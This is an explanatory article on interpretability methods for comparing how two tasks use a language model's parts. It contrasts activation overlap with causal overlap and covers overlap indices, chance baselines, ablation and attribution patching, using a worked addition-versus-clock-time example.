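# Activation overlap and causal-importance overlap: two ways to compare what two tasks use inside a language model

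## Two meanings of "using the same parts" of a model

Activation overlap and causal-importance overlap are two measures of how much two tasks share the parts of a language model. Activation overlap is the share of the model's parts that are active on both tasks. Causal-importance overlap, or causal overlap for short, is the share of parts that change the model's performance on both tasks when altered. The measures belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Saying that two tasks "use the same parts" can refer to either measure, and the two can give different results.

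The comparison is most useful when someone is about to train a model further. Suppose a language model can already add two-digit numbers, so that it writes 72 after "27 + 45 =" (task A). A developer plans to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, so that it learns to work out clock times, such as what a clock will show five hours after 9 o'clock (task B). Task B also involves addition, but with a wrap-around at twelve. The developer would like to know beforehand whether the training will build on the parts of the model that already add numbers or form separate ones, because this may affect how many examples task B needs and whether the model still adds correctly afterwards. An overlap score computed before fine-tuning is one possible way to predict this.

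### Heads, MLP blocks and neurons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the description of this process that interpretability researchers now commonly use. It centres on the residual stream, a running total kept at each token's position. The total starts as the token's list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to it. The stream carries results from earlier layers to later ones without computing anything itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

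Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block. The attention block consists of several parallel attention heads, which move information from one position to another. For example, in "27 + 45 =", a head at the equals sign might copy the digits of the two numbers. One set of weights determines which tokens the head draws on, and another determines what it copies from them, so two tasks could use the same head to move quite different information.

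The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call a feed-forward network) works on each position separately. MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers outside the field. Each block contains many neurons. A neuron computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the product back to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a built-in push in one direction, with a strength that depends on the context.

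Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. An activation is what a part of the model computes on a particular prompt. It is a single number for a neuron and a vector for a head or an MLP block. A neuron counts as active when its number is far enough from zero. A head always produces some output, so calling it active requires a cutoff, which researchers set in several ways.

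Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but ordinarily not its architecture, so a researcher can compare each head or neuron before and after. A unit in the same position may still function differently, because training may have changed its own weights or the weights of earlier layers that supply its input.

### Features

For years, neurons seemed a poor thing to count because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The most famous example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If two tasks both activate a neuron like that, the overlap may mean very little, since one task may involve cats and the other cars. Anthropic (2023) described neurons as the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding.

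The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations from one place in the model. It represents each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from those entries. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises heavy use of the dictionary. Each entry is a feature with its own direction in activation space, and most features are zero on any given input. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as mentions of a time of day. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the typical dictionary size as 16 to 128 times the length of the vector. It also notes that the rebuilt vector is not guaranteed to match the original exactly. Comparing two tasks by their SAE features therefore means comparing them within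 an approximation of the model.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue for going back to neurons instead of using SAE features. An overlap can be computed with either. A *unit* is any part of the model being compared: an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron or an SAE feature. A *component* is a coarse unit, meaning a head or a whole MLP block.

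### Active or not, important or not

What activates a unit is a separate question from how the unit then affects the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an open model from Meta that pushes the output towards the name "John" in two unrelated facts, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

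A researcher can see whether a unit is active by running the model and recording the unit's activation. To test whether the unit matters, the researcher intervenes by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value from another prompt, then lets the model finish its computation and checks whether performance on the task has changed. For each task, a unit falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is active and whether it matters. The table illustrates these cells with things from a kitchen where someone is making an omelette.

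| | Altering it changes the result | Altering it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Active** | The burner under the pan. Turn it off and there is no omelette. | The radio on the shelf. It is on the whole time, and the omelette comes out the same without it. |
| **Inactive** | The smoke alarm. It is silent, but if it went off the cook would leave the stove. | The waffle iron in the cupboard. Nobody needs it today, and switching it on would not affect the eggs. |

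Active units that don't affect the answer are common enough in principle. A unit can write strongly to the residual stream and a later layer can cancel what it wrote. Zhang and colleagues give this example when they warn that high activation does not guarantee necessity. The unit's output may also feed later parts of the model that have no bearing on the answer to this prompt.

People often forget that a unit can matter to a task while it is inactive. Imagine a unit that fires only when a clock calculation passes twelve. On "9 o'clock plus two hours" it stays at zero, and the right answer depends on that, because forcing it on might make the model wrap around when it shouldn't. A test that only switches units off will miss this unit, since it is already at zero, but a test that pastes in its value from a prompt where it fires can find it.

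An example from a real model shows how the cells work. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model "What is the color of grass?" and looked at two features, taken from a close relative of the SAE, that both fired on the question. By the usual descriptions, both were about green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red". Inhibiting the other left the answer as "Green", so that feature was a radio on this question. It was a burner on the question "What is the hex value of green?", where inhibiting it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. Its downstream connections were mostly to features for writing colours as codes.

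So a unit's cell depends on the task, and an overlap between two tasks compares the unit's cells for each. If we treat the grass question and the hex question as two tasks, and the colour-code feature fires on both, it adds to their activation overlap but cannot add to their causal overlap, because it matters to only one of them.

A unit counts towards activation overlap if it is active on both tasks (the top row of the table), and towards causal overlap if it is causally important for both (the left-hand column). A unit that is active on addition and clock times but important for neither raises only the activation score, while one that is important for both but active on neither raises only the causal score. In principle, two tasks could overlap heavily on both measures without any unit counting towards both.

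When overlap is used for forecasting, it is measured before fine-tuning, when the model may be bad at task B. Activation overlap can still be measured, because the developer only has to run the model on clock questions and record which units activate, whether or not the answers are right. Causal overlap is harder to measure. If the model answers clock questions no better than chance, damaging a unit cannot make it much worse, so hardly any unit will appear to matter. The developer then has to use a finer measure, such as the probability the model gives to the correct hour, or a version of B that the model can already partly do.

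### Reuse, transfer and interference

The developer's question, whether training on clock times will build on addition, is also ambiguous, because people tend to use "build on" for three different outcomes.

*Reuse* means that the fine-tuned model performs the new task through units that already did related work in the pretrained model. *Transfer* means that, after learning task A, the model learns task B faster or ends up better at it than it otherwise would. *Interference* means that training on B makes the model worse at A.

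Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, illustrate the last two with language lessons. Someone who knows French will learn Italian more easily than someone who knows Korean will, which is transfer, and may then start dropping Italian words into French, which is interference. In their experiments, people and small networks learn a task A, then a task B, and then face A again. The researchers measure transfer on the first attempts at B and interference on the return to A. Neither measurement involves looking inside the learner, so other evidence is needed to show that the language student reuses knowledge of French when learning Italian, though that is the natural explanation.

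The three often occur together, which is why people confuse them, but each can occur without the others. The best-documented case is transfer without reuse, at least for image models. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) distinguishes the benefit of inheriting useful features from that of inheriting weights whose overall statistics happen to suit further training. A network could benefit from those statistics without using any of the inherited features. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) bases its experiments on the same distinction, comparing networks that start training from the pretrained weights, from weights that keep only the pretrained statistics, and from ordinary random weights.

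Reuse without transfer is what happens when the old tool is the wrong one. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, borrow the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark about the man who has only a hammer and treats everything as a nail. A network that has a unit specialised for task A can adapt that unit to task B, bring an idle unit into service, or do some of each. If B is a screw, adapting the hammer may gain nothing. (Lee and colleagues call the recruitment of an idle unit "node activation", which has nothing to do with activation overlap.)

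Whether reuse leads to interference depends on what training does to the reused units. Fine-tuning might leave the addition units unchanged and train the model to send clock questions through them, applying the wrap-around at the end. Addition would then still work. If training instead changes the addition units so that they wrap at twelve, the model may begin to answer that 9 + 5 is 2. Interference can also happen without reuse. Even if the model handles clock times with entirely different units, fine-tuning can change the weights in an early layer so that the addition units receive garbled input.

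An overlap score could therefore predict any one of these outcomes without predicting the other two. If addition and clock times have a high causal overlap, training on clock times is likely to change units that addition depends on. The score might then predict interference well, even if the model learns clock times no faster than usual. If the activation overlap is high but the causal overlap is low, the model may already represent the relevant numbers when it reads a clock question, without yet doing anything useful with them. That could speed up learning, whichever units end up carrying out the new task.

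Transfer, interference and reuse also require different checks. To check for transfer, the developer needs a comparison model that never learned to add but was trained on the same clock questions. To check for interference, the developer only needs to test addition again after fine-tuning. Only the check for reuse requires intervening on the fine-tuned model's units.

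## Computing the overlap of what two tasks activate

Measuring activation overlap takes little compute, because the researcher only records which units are active on each task and compares the two records, without gradients or interventions. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) recorded the MLP neurons of a three-billion-parameter model over 44 million tokens in about five hours on one GPU, and a comparison of two tasks may need only a few hundred short prompts. Choosing the units, the prompts and the cutoff for "active" is harder, because each choice can change the score severalfold.

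### Units, prompts and positions

The researcher first chooses which kind of unit to compare. Neurons and SAE features suit this measure better than heads, which can only be ranked by the size of their output. The kind of unit also affects how much overlap is found. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of neurons separately for mathematics, coding and general text. Of the MLP neurons selected for any of the three, about 8.5% were selected for all three. For neurons in the attention blocks, the figure was about 26%.

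The next step is to choose the prompts and the token positions at which to read the activations. In "27 + 45 =", the model reads a number at "27" and has to produce an answer at the equals sign. Kabakibo and colleagues add up each neuron's activity over all tokens, which mixes reading with answering. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, read only the last token of the prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, read the position where the model gives its answer. They can leave out the question because a soft prompt, a string of trained vectors placed before the input, specifies each task. For addition and clock times, the last token is a sensible default, though the model may do some of the computation at earlier tokens.

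### What counts as active

The simplest rule counts a neuron as active if its value is above zero. Su and colleagues use it on models whose neurons set every negative value to zero, so a value above zero means the neuron is on. The rule suits SAE features for the same reason. It has no parameters to tune, and a task that engages more units gets a larger set of active units.

The rule fails for the gated MLP blocks that many recent models use. A gated neuron's value is the product of two numbers. It is rarely exactly zero, and a large negative value writes as much to the residual stream as a large positive one, but in the opposite direction. Kabakibo and colleagues therefore use absolute values. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) avoids a cutoff by comparing the distributions of a neuron's values on two languages and measuring the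 area that the two curves share.

With many prompts, the researcher also has to decide how often a unit must fire to be counted. Counting every unit that fires at least once is a poor rule because the set grows with the number of prompts. A neuron that fires on 1% of prompts has a 63% chance of firing at least once in a hundred prompts. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, require a value above zero on more than 20% of inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) sets the threshold at 90% of examples and also requires the feature to fire reliably across differently worded families of prompts, which leaves between 4 and 78 features per task. A high threshold keeps only units common to the whole task, so it would discard a unit that fires only when a clock calculation passes twelve.

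We can also rank the units by mean activation and keep the top k, as Pan and colleagues do with 500 neurons per layer. This works for gated neurons and makes the two sets equal in size, which simplifies the arithmetic below. But it keeps 500 neurons per layer even if the task engages only fifty, or five thousand. It also favours rare, strong responses. A neuron that reaches 8 on one prompt in ten has a higher mean than one that sits at 0.5 on every prompt, but the 20% rule would keep only the second.

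The last common rule counts a unit only if it is more active on the task than on unrelated text, which removes general-purpose units. Kervadec and colleagues use a version of this rule to find units typical of one kind of prompt. They select units that are among the 20% most often active on that kind and the 20% least often active on the others. The comparison text must come from neither of the two tasks being compared. If a researcher defines addition units as those more active on addition than on clock times, and clock units as the reverse, the overlap will always be zero because no unit can meet both definitions.

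### The Jaccard index and the binary cosine

Call the set of units active on addition A and the set active on clock times B. The Jaccard index is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For the binary cosine, the researcher writes each task as a long list of ones and zeros, one entry per unit, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This reduces to

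cosine = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

Su and colleagues call this the "overlapping rate of activated neurons" and devised it to predict whether a soft prompt trained for one task would work on another.

Suppose the model has 10,000 neurons, each task activates 1,000 of them, and 400 are active on both. The union contains 1,600 neurons, so the Jaccard index is 400/1,600 = 0.25, while the cosine similarity is 400/1,000 = 0.4. One paper could therefore report "25% overlap" and another "40% overlap" for the same data.

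The formulas differ more when the sets are unequal in size. If clock times activate only 100 neurons, all of which are among the 1,000 that addition activates, the Jaccard index is 0.1 and the cosine is 0.32. Dividing the size of the intersection by the size of the smaller set gives 1. This last figure is the most useful for a developer who wants to know whether clock times need anything that addition doesn't already activate.

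### What chance alone produces

Two sets of units overlap somewhat even if they are chosen at random. If each task activates a fraction p of the units, independently of the other, then on average a fraction p² is active on both and 2p − p² on at least one. The expected Jaccard index is therefore about p/(2 − p), and the expected cosine is about p. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves that for unequal fractions p and q, the expected index is pq/(p + q − pq). The paper compares which species live on which islands, but the same mathematics applies to units and tasks.

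| Share of units active on each task | Expected Jaccard index | Expected binary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.250 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.667 | 0.80 |

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing which row it belongs to. Kabakibo and colleagues took the top 40% of neurons for question answering, summarisation and translation. One of their analyses gives a cross-task overlap of 68 to 72%. Another gives 24 to 26%, and they take this lower figure as proof that each task activates its own neurons. They give no formula with either figure. If the lower one is a Jaccard index, it is what random sets would produce. If it is the share of one task's neurons that also belong to the other's, chance is 40%, and the tasks would share fewer neurons than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the first analysis.

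Small scores can mislead in the other direction if they aren't compared with chance. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) selected the roughly fifty model dimensions that best reveal each of six text generators' writing. The average Jaccard index between generators was only 0.073, but random sets of that size, drawn from 9,216 dimensions, would score about 0.003, so the overlap was some 24 times chance. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports indices below 0.003 between the top 2% of neurons for different languages and describes them as near zero, but chance is 0.010. Scores that far below chance suggest that the selection rule itself reduced the overlap, as a contrastive rule can.

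Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, show that the same Jaccard index can mean more overlap than chance or less. An index of 0.6 is far above chance if each task activates 10% of the units but below chance if each activates 80%. They propose an index based on the odds ratio instead. In the example with 10,000 neurons, 40% of the neurons active on addition are also active on clock times, compared with about 7% of the other neurons. The odds ratio is 9.3, and its natural logarithm is 2.2. The logarithm is zero for independent sets of any size, so this index is better for comparing pairs of tasks that activate very different numbers of units.

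Statistical significance is little help here. By the formula of Chung and colleagues, the chance value of 0.053 has a standard deviation of about 0.005 for 10,000 neurons, so a Jaccard index of 0.07 is highly significant even though the overlap is very slight.

A task does not overlap perfectly even with itself, so the top of the scale needs checking too. When Su and colleagues trained two soft prompts for the same task from different random starts, the cosine in the top three layers of their largest model averaged 0.62. Between different tasks it averaged 0.46, which is much closer to that ceiling than to 1. Splitting each task's prompts in half and comparing the halves gives a similar ceiling with almost no extra work.

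### Units that are active on everything

The chance formula wrongly assumes that every unit is equally likely to be active. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 neurons fire on any text, and each task activates another 500 at random. The two sets then share about 526 neurons, and the Jaccard index is 0.36, nearly seven times the chance value, even though the tasks have nothing specific in common.

The simplest remedy is to record which units are active on an unrelated task, remove them from both sets as a baseline, and recompute the index. In the example, the index falls to 0.027, which is exactly the value expected by chance for the remaining neurons. Subtraction can remove units that both tasks need, since a unit that fires on all text may still be necessary for them, so it is best to report the index before and after. Subtraction also doesn't remove units that are active on both tasks but matter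 to neither.

Units that never fire should be left out of the total when computing a chance level, because including them makes that level too low. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average Jaccard index of 0.906 between the features active on nine tasks, but only 50 of the dictionary's 4,096 features ever fired. If each task used about 95% of those 50, choosing them at random would give an index of 0.905. The paper warns that such saturation may have inflated the figure.

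A finer correction draws random sets that account for how often each unit normally fires. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this to single features, comparing each with 20 random firing patterns of the same size, because rare features overlap little by chance. With a dozen or more tasks, researchers can also compare the overlaps with each other. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles the domain labels 10,000 times to test whether tasks from the same domain overlap more than tasks from different domains. Units that are active on every task raise the average overlap both within and across domains, so they can't produce a difference between the two averages by themselves.

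### Shared templates and vocabulary

Formatting alone changes a large part of what is active. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) slightly altered 1,000 prompts and compared the active SAE features at the end of a phrase that appeared in every version. The Jaccard index was 0.78 after swapping a word, such as one person's name for another, 0.69 after adding extra punctuation, and 0.38 after putting the same request inside a format wrapper, which could be as little as the label "Prompt:" in front of it.

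Kervadec and colleagues found something similar with neurons. The neurons activated by two prompts for the same factual question overlapped by 33 to 66% when people had written both prompts or the same algorithm had generated both, but by only 13 to 26% when the prompts were of different kinds. Since format affects overlap even within one task, a shared format can presumably make two different tasks look like the same task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports high overlap between tasks that share a multiple-choice format, even among causally selected units.

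Shared vocabulary also adds to the overlap. Addition and clock questions both contain digits, so units that merely respond to digits will count towards their overlap. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that respond more to reasoning text than to other text, and traced the vast majority to particular words or short phrases.

To correct for overlap that comes from a shared template, the developer can add a control task. If the two tasks are "9 + 5 =" and "9 o'clock + 5 hours =", written in one template, the control could use the same template and numbers but ask for the larger number instead of the sum. The overlap between addition and clock times is evidence about adding only to the extent that it exceeds what each shares with the control. The developer can also put addition and clock times in different templates, since any overlap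 that remains does not come from the template.

### Layers and thresholds

Pan and colleagues measured how overlap changes with depth in a 36-layer model. They ran the model on questions from 14 academic subjects, took the 500 neurons with the highest mean activation in each layer for each subject, and compared the sets. Each layer has 11,008 neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share about 23. At layer 5, nearly every pair of subjects overlapped heavily. At layers 15 and 25, related subjects still did, but unrelated ones overlapped less, most clearly at layer 25. At layer 35, the overlap rose again and the groups of related subjects became less distinct.

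Early layers mostly process surface features of the text, and almost any two tasks activate them similarly. In the largest model that Su and colleagues tested, the average cosine in the bottom three layers was 0.80 for the same task and 0.76 for tasks of different types. In the top three layers, it was 0.62 and 0.46. Averaging over all layers therefore weakens the useful contrast by including layers that barely distinguish between tasks.

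The two studies disagree about the last layers, which Su and colleagues found to be the most task-specific. The difference in answer format may explain the disagreement. Pan and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, so the final layers always have to produce a letter. Su and colleagues compared tasks with different answer words, such as "positive" for one and "yes" for another. Addition and clock-time problems both have numeric answers, so the final layers may look alike on both tasks for that reason alone.

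There is therefore no fixed range of layers to recommend. A developer can compute the score layer by layer and keep the layers where two halves of the same task overlap much more than two unrelated tasks do. The developer should choose these layers using control tasks, before looking at the pair of interest, to avoid picking the layers that give the desired answer. The choice of cutoff can bias the result in the same way, so the developer should compute the index for the top 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of units and compare each value with its own chance level. This takes no further runs of the model, and a result that holds at only one cutoff is probably a product of that cutoff.

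## Computing the overlap of what matters causally, and what each method costs

To compute causal overlap, a researcher scores how much each unit matters to addition, does the same for clock times, and compares the two lists. The researcher can measure each score by overwriting the unit's activation and running the altered model, or use a calculation to estimate what that run would show. Running the altered model is accurate but slow when there are many units, while the estimates are fast but can be badly wrong for some units.

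### Ablation

The simplest score, from ablation, is the drop in performance on a set of addition problems when the researcher overwrites one unit's activation. The score's meaning depends on the replacement value.

Zero ablation overwrites the activation with zeros. It needs no other prompts, but some units are never near zero in normal use. Zeroing those units gives later layers input unlike anything in training, and the layers may fail for that reason alone. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes two alternatives as more principled. Mean ablation replaces the activation with the unit's average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the unit's value on one other prompt. Both keep the model closer to its usual activations. They also remove less than zero ablation does, because they delete only the information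 that varies across the prompts and leave what the prompts have in common.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on every addition problem, and later layers rely on that value to treat the prompt as arithmetic. Zero ablation sets the value to 0, which may ruin the answer. Mean ablation over addition problems replaces the value with its average, which is also 5, so the neuron appears not to matter. If clock questions need the same neuron in the same way, it adds to the causal overlap under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. Both results are valid, because zero ablation finds everything the task needs, including general support such as recognising English, while mean ablation finds what distinguishes one addition problem from another. Averaging over ordinary text instead of addition problems would make the neuron appear to matter again, so a score is hard to interpret unless the researcher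 states which prompts went into the average.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the two on circuits, which are sets of units that a researcher has selected as causally important for a task. Across 180 combinations of model, ablated circuit and test task, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for components and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. These experiments removed whole circuits at once, so they don't measure how well the two methods agree about a single unit.

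### Activation patching

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen partner prompt. The researcher writes a clean input, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted input, which differs as little as possible but has a different answer or lacks the key information. For addition, the clean input could be "27 + 45 =" and the corrupted input "27 + 41 =". The procedure has four steps:

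1. Run the model on the corrupted input and save every unit's activation.
2. Run it on the clean input and record a metric, such as how strongly the model prefers 72 to 68.
3. Run it on the clean input again, overwriting one unit's activation with the saved corrupted value, and record the metric again.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

In symbols, with L for the metric and u for the unit:

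effect(u) = L(clean input, with u set to its corrupted value) − L(clean input)

The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for every unit, does the same for many pairs of prompts, and averages the results. The two prompts here differ by one digit, so a unit that only detects arithmetic has the same activation on both, and patching it changes nothing.

The corrupted input therefore determines which units the experiment identifies as important. Using "27 + 41 =" identifies units that carry the second number, while "27 − 45 =" would identify units that register the operation. For clock times, the developer could change the starting hour. They could also pair a sum that passes twelve with one that doesn't, which would identify any units that handle the wrap-around. If the corrupted inputs change a number in one task and the operation in the other, the two sets of important units may differ only because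 the experiments tested for different information.

Published experiments have this problem too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* corrupts the inputs for two sets of multiple-choice science questions by reordering the answer options, so that a different letter is correct. The scientific content stays the same, so a unit that recalls the relevant fact probably changes little between the two runs. Patching is then more likely to pick out units that connect the right option to its letter, which every multiple-choice task needs. This may explain part of the high overlap between tasks that share the format.

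A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether a unit is necessary, while putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose two heads both carry the number 45 to the equals sign, and either one is enough. Corrupting one of them changes nothing because the other still supplies the number, so neither looks important. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run brings back the right answer, so both look important. If instead one head carries the tens digit and the other the units digit, corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one doesn't fix it.

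The scores also depend on the metric. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so a unit scores zero if intervening on it cuts the probability of 72 from 90% to 60%. Probability is a finer measure, but it exaggerates effects near the point where one answer overtakes another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends using at least one metric that is roughly linear in the logits, the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

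*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives an idea of the size of these effects. The experiment patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, while it recalled facts, and computed a ratio that expresses how strongly the last token of the subject's name stands out. When the inputs were corrupted by replacing tokens, the ratio was 4.33 measured by probability and 1.22 measured by logit difference. With random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

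Miller and colleagues list six such choices, including the replacement value, the token positions and the direction of patching. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices, and that a circuit's measured quality is highly sensitive to them. It would therefore be a mistake to compute the overlap between an addition circuit from one paper and a clock circuit from another, because both tasks have to go through the same procedure.

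### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each unit and each pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the results for all units at once.

The derivation takes one step. Hold everything about the clean run fixed except the activation a of one unit. The metric L is then a function of a, and we want to know how much L changes when a moves from its clean value to its corrupted value. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the function by a straight line that touches it at the clean value:

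L(a_corrupted) ≈ L(a_clean) + (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

Here ∂L/∂a is the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes, measured in the clean run. Subtracting L(a_clean) from both sides leaves the estimated effect of patching:

score(u) = Σ (a_corrupted − a_clean) × ∂L/∂a

The sum runs over all the numbers in the unit's activation and over all token positions. For one neuron at one position, the sum is a single product. If the neuron's activation is 2.0 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run, and the gradient of the logit difference is 0.8, the score is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.8 = −1.2. Patching the neuron should lower the logit difference by about 1.2.

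The method is fast because one backward pass computes the gradient for every activation in the model. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted activations. Scoring 350,000 neurons then takes one multiplication per neuron at each position.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the same formula to the connections between components, which are far more numerous. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks but 32,491 connections. To compare two tasks by units, a researcher who has scored connections can add up the absolute scores of the connections at each unit, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) does.

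### Where the estimate fails

A straight line is a poor approximation to a function that bends. Suppose a unit has activation h and the metric is min(h, 1), which rises with h until h reaches 1 and then stays flat. Let h be 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. But the gradient at h = 3 is 0, so the attribution score is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. This failure, called saturation, makes the unit that determines the whole result appear not to matter.

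Patching in the opposite direction produces a different error. The gradient at the corrupted value h = 0 is 1, so the estimate is 3 × 1 = 3, which is three times the true value.

Integrated gradients solve the problem by averaging the gradient along the path between the two inputs. As h goes from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying by the distance gives 1/3 × 3 = 1, which is the true effect.

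Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used this idea in a method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs in m different proportions, computes the gradient for each blend, and uses the average in place of the single gradient. They recommend m = 5, which gives a coarse average. In the example, five evenly spaced points at h = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0 give an average gradient of 0.2 and an estimate of 0.6. Starting at the corrupted end, with points at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, gives an estimate of 1.2. Either estimate is far better than 0 and would probably keep the unit among the most important ones. Real networks add another source of error because the method blends the inputs, and the unit's own activation may not move in a straight line between its two values.

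The choice of metric can make every gradient zero. Some researchers measure the effect of patching by the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is never negative and is 0 when nothing has changed, so it is at its minimum on the clean run and its gradient there is zero. Attribution patching therefore cannot work with this metric, as Syed and colleagues point out, but EAP-IG can because it also computes gradients at points other than the clean input.

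In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied attribution patching in models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes of missed units. One is saturation inside attention heads. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change barely moves the attention weights, although a large change might redirect them completely. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the model.

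The other cause is cancellation. Suppose that patching a head lowers the logit difference by 10 through the head's direct contribution to the output and raises it by 9 through later layers that compensate, so the true effect is a drop of 1. If the gradient overstates the compensation by 10%, giving 9.9 instead of 9, the estimated drop is only 0.1. To catch such units, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute results. But cancellation tends to depend on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs removes much of the problem. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons scored over many prompts, and adding the attention correction for heads.

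Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the activation difference but multiplies it by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of the ordinary gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The coefficient comes from a modified backward pass that treats some quantities, such as the scale of normalisation layers, as constants. For a curved activation function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the local slope. In the saturation example, that ratio is 1/3 at the clean input, so the estimate is again 1/3 × 3 = 1. But the ratio doesn't depend on the corrupted input. If the corrupted value were 1.5 instead of 0, patching would change nothing, but RelP would still estimate an effect of 0.5.

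RelP takes the same number of passes as attribution patching, but the researcher has to choose rules that suit each model architecture. Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to name the person who received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The advantage was smaller on Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, where the correlation was 0.471 for attribution patching and 0.622 for RelP.

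### How close the estimate comes on a large model

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared attribution patching with exact patching on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta with 5,120 attention heads. The model had to continue sequences of words that followed abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. For exact patching, they took each head's average output over the clean prompts, pasted it into prompts whose pattern had been destroyed, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

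The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of .983, which suggests near-perfect agreement, but their Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the heads, was .60. The lists of the top 20, 50 and 150 heads overlapped by 95%, 90% and 91%.

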